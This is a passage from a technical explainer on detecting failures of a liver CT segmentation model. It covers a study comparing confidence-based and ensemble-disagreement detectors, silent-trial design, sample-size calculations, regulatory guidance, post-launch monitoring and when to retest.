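The researchers wanted the detectors to flag failures, which they defined as outlines that need edits on at least 10% of the liver slices. They set the thresholds on 400 MD Anderson patients, then tested the detectors internally on another 400 and externally on 100 patients from 69 outside sites in seven countries, with one scan per patient. The internal scans came from ten scanner models and the external ones from 31.

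Nobody had drawn correct outlines for these routine scans, so readers judged the model's outlines by eye. A radiologist with seven years' experience worked alone to label the threshold group. In the two test groups, the same radiologist, a second radiologist and a postdoctoral researcher each graded every outline from 1 to 5, and a majority vote decided which ones had failed.

Three of the six detectors rely on the model's confidence: maximum softmax, energy, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. The other three measure disagreement between the five copies. One of these, Pairwise DSC, averages the Dice coefficient over all pairs of copies. Bennett and colleagues took it from an earlier benchmark, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), and adapted it into their own detector, Pairwise Surface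 DSC:

1. Each of the five copies outlines the liver.
2. For each of the ten pairs of outlines, the detector finds the share of surface points that lie within 2 mm of the other outline.
3. It averages the ten shares and subtracts the result from 1 to get the novelty score.

The change matters because the liver is large. If one copy outlines 1,500 ml of liver and another leaves out a 60 ml tip, their Dice coefficient is still 0.98, but many surface points around the tip will be more than 2 mm apart. The threshold was 0.0033, so the detector flags a scan when more than about 0.33% of surface points disagree. The detector needs little extra computing because the model runs all five copies anyway.

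The researchers set each detector's threshold by maximizing Youden's J on the threshold group. The false-alarm rate here is the share of acceptable outlines that a detector flagged.

| Detector | Internal failures caught | Internal false-alarm rate | Internal AUROC | External failures caught | External false-alarm rate | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7 of 13 | 20% | 0.64 | 2 of 5 | 48% | 0.60 |
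| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 4% | 0.56 | 1 of 5 | 17% | 0.47 |
| Ensemble | 10 of 13 | 37% | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Pairwise DSC | 11 of 13 | 23% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 13 of 13 | 12% | 0.97 | 5 of 5 | 23% | 1.00 |

Pairwise Surface DSC flagged 59 of the 400 internal scans, and 13 of those were failures. The other 46 were false alarms, but reviewing 59 scans chosen at random would have found only about two failures.

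### How far to trust the perfect score

The detector's perfect score is based on only 18 failures. The exact 95% interval for the share of failures caught is 75% to 100% for 13 out of 13, and 48% to 100% for five out of five. The paper reports 1.00 to 1.00 for both because the detector caught every failure that the bootstrap could resample. Pairwise DSC missed two of the same 18 failures, so there is no good evidence that the new detector catches more. The new detector has a clearer advantage in false alarms, with 46 in the internal test against about 89 for Pairwise DSC.

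The false-alarm rate nearly doubled between the two tests, from 12% to 23%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The outlines were no worse, averaging a grade of 4.49 on external scans and 4.47 on internal ones. A hospital that used MD Anderson's threshold could therefore get nearly twice as many false alarms even if the model worked just as well on its scans.

I think the readers' disagreement is the bigger problem. By majority vote, the readers classed 3% of internal scans and 5% of external ones as failures, but the radiologist who had labelled the threshold group classed 10% and 12% as failures. The failures that a majority agreed on were probably the most obvious ones, which are easier to catch.

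Bennett and colleagues don't report how many failures the detector caught by that radiologist's standard, but their other figures allow an estimate. In the threshold group, the radiologist found 52 failures among 400 scans, and the best Youden's J for Pairwise Surface DSC was 0.64. The threshold group and the internal test group are random samples from the same pool, so the detector should flag about 59 scans in each. If s is the share of failures caught and a is the false-alarm rate, then

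s − a = 0.64 and 52s + 348a = 59,

which gives s = 0.70 and a = 0.06. By this standard, the detector caught about 37 of the 52 failures and missed 15. Many of the 15 may have been borderline outlines that the other two readers would have accepted.

Some may also have been errors that all five copies shared. The model's most common failure was to leave out part of an enlarged left lobe. If every copy cuts off the lobe at the same place, the copies agree and the novelty score stays low.

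The study also did not test detectors on the wrong scans that a hospital might send by mistake, because the researchers kept only scans labelled as showing the liver and removed those that were non-diagnostic or showed only part of it. They also invented the winning detector, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than a second test by the same group. They have published their code, and a hospital that already runs several copies of its model could try the detector with little extra work.

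### Fixing the requirements first

The hospital should write down its requirements before the test, starting with what counts as a failure. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counted an outline as a failure if its Dice coefficient was below 0.95, because outlines above that are unlikely to need editing, but considered 0.80 acceptable for clinical use. It advises choosing the cut-off to suit each use. A surgeon deciding how much liver to remove needs a better outline than a researcher averaging liver volumes over thousands of patients.

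Here are some invented requirements, with the results that Pairwise Surface DSC would have had:

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% limit on the miss rate | At most 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Share of scans flagged | At most 15% | 15% | 27% |
| Share of flags that are right | At least 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Wrong or unusable scans flagged | At least 95% | Not tested | Not tested |

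The detector would fail both tests, though only narrowly in the first. Pooling the two tests would lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 19%, which would pass, but it would hide how much the workload differs between sites. The team should specify in the plan, in advance, whether it may pool results and which patient groups it will examine separately.

The people who will have to work within the limits should set them. If the radiology department can review ten flagged scans a day and the model processes 100, a detector that flags 15% of scans will flag five more a day than the department can review.

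### Running the detector silently

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the detector to its working systems but hides the results from the staff treating the patients. The uses of such trials listed in *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) include choosing thresholds and testing how a system fits into the workflow. A hospital needs one group of patients for choosing a threshold and a later group for testing it.

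There is no standard design to copy. mivision's *Global Guidelines Needed For Safer AI Use In Medicine* reports that a review led by Adelaide University found huge variations in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. The weaknesses of the liver study suggest this procedure:

1. Freeze the downstream model, the detector, the threshold and the software that prepares the data, and record their versions.
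2. Score every case that reaches the model, in order of arrival. Keep the wrong body parts, incomplete records and failed scans.
3. Have at least two reviewers judge all the flagged cases and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Mix the two sets together and hide the novelty scores.
4. Compare the results with the written requirements.
5. If the team changes anything because of the results, repeat the test on new patients.

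Reviewers also need a quick way to reach the treating doctor. Although the detector is silent during the trial, the model may already be in use, so a reviewer could find a badly wrong outline the day before an operation.

Health records need less manual review. For the discharge model, a database query can count how many patients on a ventilator the detector did not flag. Seven days after each prediction, the hospital can also check whether the model's errors were larger for flagged patients than for unflagged ones. Reviewers still need to judge whether the model should have been used for patients who were not on a ventilator.

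### How many unflagged cases to read

If nobody reads the unflagged cases, the hospital can't know what the detector missed. Reading all of them is expensive, so the team needs to know how many randomly chosen cases are enough.

Suppose the detector correctly flags T failures in the trial and leaves U cases unflagged. Reviewers read n of the unflagged cases and find no failures. The upper 95% limit on the share of unflagged cases that are failures is then about 3.7/n, so the detector missed at most about 3.7U/n failures. Dividing this by all the failures, caught and missed, gives the highest plausible miss rate. Setting that rate to m, the most the hospital will accept, and solving for n gives

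n = 3.7 · (U/T) · (1 − m)/m.

In the internal liver test, U was 341 and T was 13, a ratio of about 26. The second column below is calculated from this ratio. The third gives the smallest trial size that would provide enough unflagged cases if the detector flagged 15% of patients.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Unflagged cases to read | Patients in the trial, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 110 |
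| 30% | 230 | 270 |
| 20% | 390 | 460 |
| 10% | 870 | 1,020 |
| 5% | 1,840 | 2,160 |

MD Anderson had 892 eligible patients in six months. At that pace, a trial would take about three months to show a miss rate below 20%, and well over a year to show one below 5%.

A longer trial doesn't reduce the reading, because U and T grow together and their ratio stays about the same. But it covers more seasons, scanners and rare diseases, and it gives a more reliable value for T. The formula treats T as known, although chance can easily change it in a short trial.

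The numbers hold only if reviewers find no failures in the sample. If they find one among 390 unflagged scans, the highest plausible miss rate rises from 20% to 27%. A sample of that size from MD Anderson would probably contain about 17 failures by the stricter radiologist's standard, so even a modest trial would show the difference between the readers.

Reviewers could check a larger share of the unflagged cases that score just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. This helps them find examples of misses, but the formula no longer applies because it assumes a random sample. The team would have to estimate the number of misses separately for each range of scores and add the estimates.

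### Comparing care with and without the detector

A detector that passes the silent trial could still make care worse. Staff may check an output less carefully when the detector gives no warning, and a silent trial can't reveal this because staff don't see its warnings.

Suppose doctors notice 80% of bad outlines without a detector. With one, they notice 95% of the bad outlines it flags but only 40% of those it misses, because they are reassured when no warning appears. A detector that flags every bad outline would raise the overall rate to 95%, but one that flags 70% would lower it slightly, to 78.5% (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%). A hospital can replace these invented figures with its own measurements.

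One way to test the warnings is a reader study, in which the same doctors judge the same scans with and without the warnings, several weeks apart and in a different order. The team counts the bad outlines the doctors accepted, the good ones they redrew, and the time they spent. Doctors may be unusually alert in such studies, which usually include more failures than they would meet in a normal week. The hospital could then switch the warnings on in some randomly chosen weeks and off in others.

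The comparison should also include simpler alternatives to the detector. If doctors already check every outline carefully, the detector may only add work. If most failures have one cause, such as an enlarged left lobe, retraining the model on more of these patients might help more than warning about them.

### What regulators ask for

None of the main regulatory texts requires an out-of-distribution detector. They call for manufacturers to control the risks that such a detector addresses, but do not specify how.

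The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes into the most detail. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a device that uses AI. It asks them to describe any quality checks on the input data, including AI-based ones, and to explain how they chose any thresholds. A manufacturer would therefore have to describe an OOD detector only if its device included one.

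The draft also recommends testing how well the model withstands foreseeable changes in its inputs. It recommends setting success criteria in advance, justifying the sample size, reporting results by patient group and equipment type, and keeping the test data hidden from the developers. It suggests that data from at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

These are recommendations, and FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, "not for implementation", in July 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the agency.

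The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) lists out-of-distribution inputs among the risks that manufacturers should consider. It also mentions silent trials and calls for ways to check whether inputs meet a device's specifications at each site. The forum is a group of national regulators, but the draft describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance.

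IMDRF's final principles, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), are more general. They call for tests under clinically relevant conditions, an assessment of how people and the device perform together, and monitoring after launch. Users should also know the acceptable inputs and the device's limitations. A hospital buying a model can use that list of inputs to write its first rules and choose its first OOD test groups.

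European law also doesn't prescribe a method. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires software to perform reliably for its intended use and requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to let the people overseeing them notice anomalies. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices.

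### Monitoring after launch

The share of cases flagged is the easiest thing to monitor because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. If a model processes 100 scans a week and the detector normally flags 15% of them, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 3.6. Chance alone would produce 26 or more flags in only about one week in 300, so a count that high is worth investigating. At the flag rate seen in MD Anderson's external test, a typical week would have 27 flags.

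A slow change may not show in weekly counts. A rise in the flag rate from 15% to 19% adds only four flags a week, about one standard deviation. Over ten weeks it adds 40, or 3.5 standard deviations, so the team should also check totals over longer periods. It should break the counts down by scanner and ward, since a new fault in one machine may barely change the overall rate. The team should also investigate a sudden drop, which may mean the detector is receiving blank or repeated data.

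The model can get worse while the share of flagged cases stays steady, because novelty scores can't detect a change in outcomes among patients whose records look the same. Reviewers should keep reading a few randomly chosen unflagged cases. If they read 20 a month and find no failures in a year, at most about 1.5% of unflagged cases are failures. At the liver model's rates, the miss rate could still be as high as 29%, so a sample this size can reveal a serious decline but not a small one.

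FDA's draft suggests also monitoring the causes of trouble, such as missing values, duplicate records, and changes in the patients or in how staff use the device. IMDRF's draft adds that frequent overrides by doctors may be worth investigating even when the model's own figures look normal. It also recommends deciding in advance which results will trigger an investigation or an update. For example, the hospital might agree to hide the model's outputs for one scanner's images if reviewers find two serious failures on them in a month.

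Manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring, according to the same draft, but they may depend on hospitals for much of the data. The contract should say who counts the flags, who reads the samples and who can switch the model off.

### Changes that call for a new test

Some changes make the old test results unreliable straight away, so the hospital shouldn't wait for monitoring to detect them.

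| Change | Why the old results may not hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The novelty scores and the model's failures may both change | Set a new threshold and repeat the silent trial |
| New scanner | False alarms may rise even if the model works well | Run silently on that scanner, then read the flagged scans and a sample of the rest |
| New scan or treatment protocol | Inputs may shift for every patient at once | Same as for a new scanner, using patients seen since the change |
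| New data software | Values may change although the patients have not | Process stored cases with both versions and investigate any difference in scores |
| New group of patients or new use | The old definition of an ID patient no longer fits | Rewrite the requirements and repeat the whole trial |

A model update is the change that takes the most work to test. Bennett and colleagues warn that the old threshold may work less well on an updated model, and that finding new failures by hand is impractical on a large scale. The team has to review the new model's outlines rather than simply reuse its old collection of failures, because the new model may outline those livers correctly and fail on others. By majority vote, the 400 internal test scans contained only 13 failures, too few to set a threshold precisely.

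A percentile threshold is easier to reset because it doesn't require examples of failures, but reviewers still have to read a sample of unflagged cases to estimate the miss rate.

In the United States, a manufacturer can get some changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA published the final version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. Writing about an earlier edition in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, Vecchione said a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. A manufacturer could use such a plan to specify how it will reset the detector's threshold after each update and which requirements the detector must then meet.

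Until the new test is finished, the hospital can keep using the old version of the model with its old threshold. If a new scanner or protocol makes that impossible, doctors should check every output, whether or not the detector flags it.
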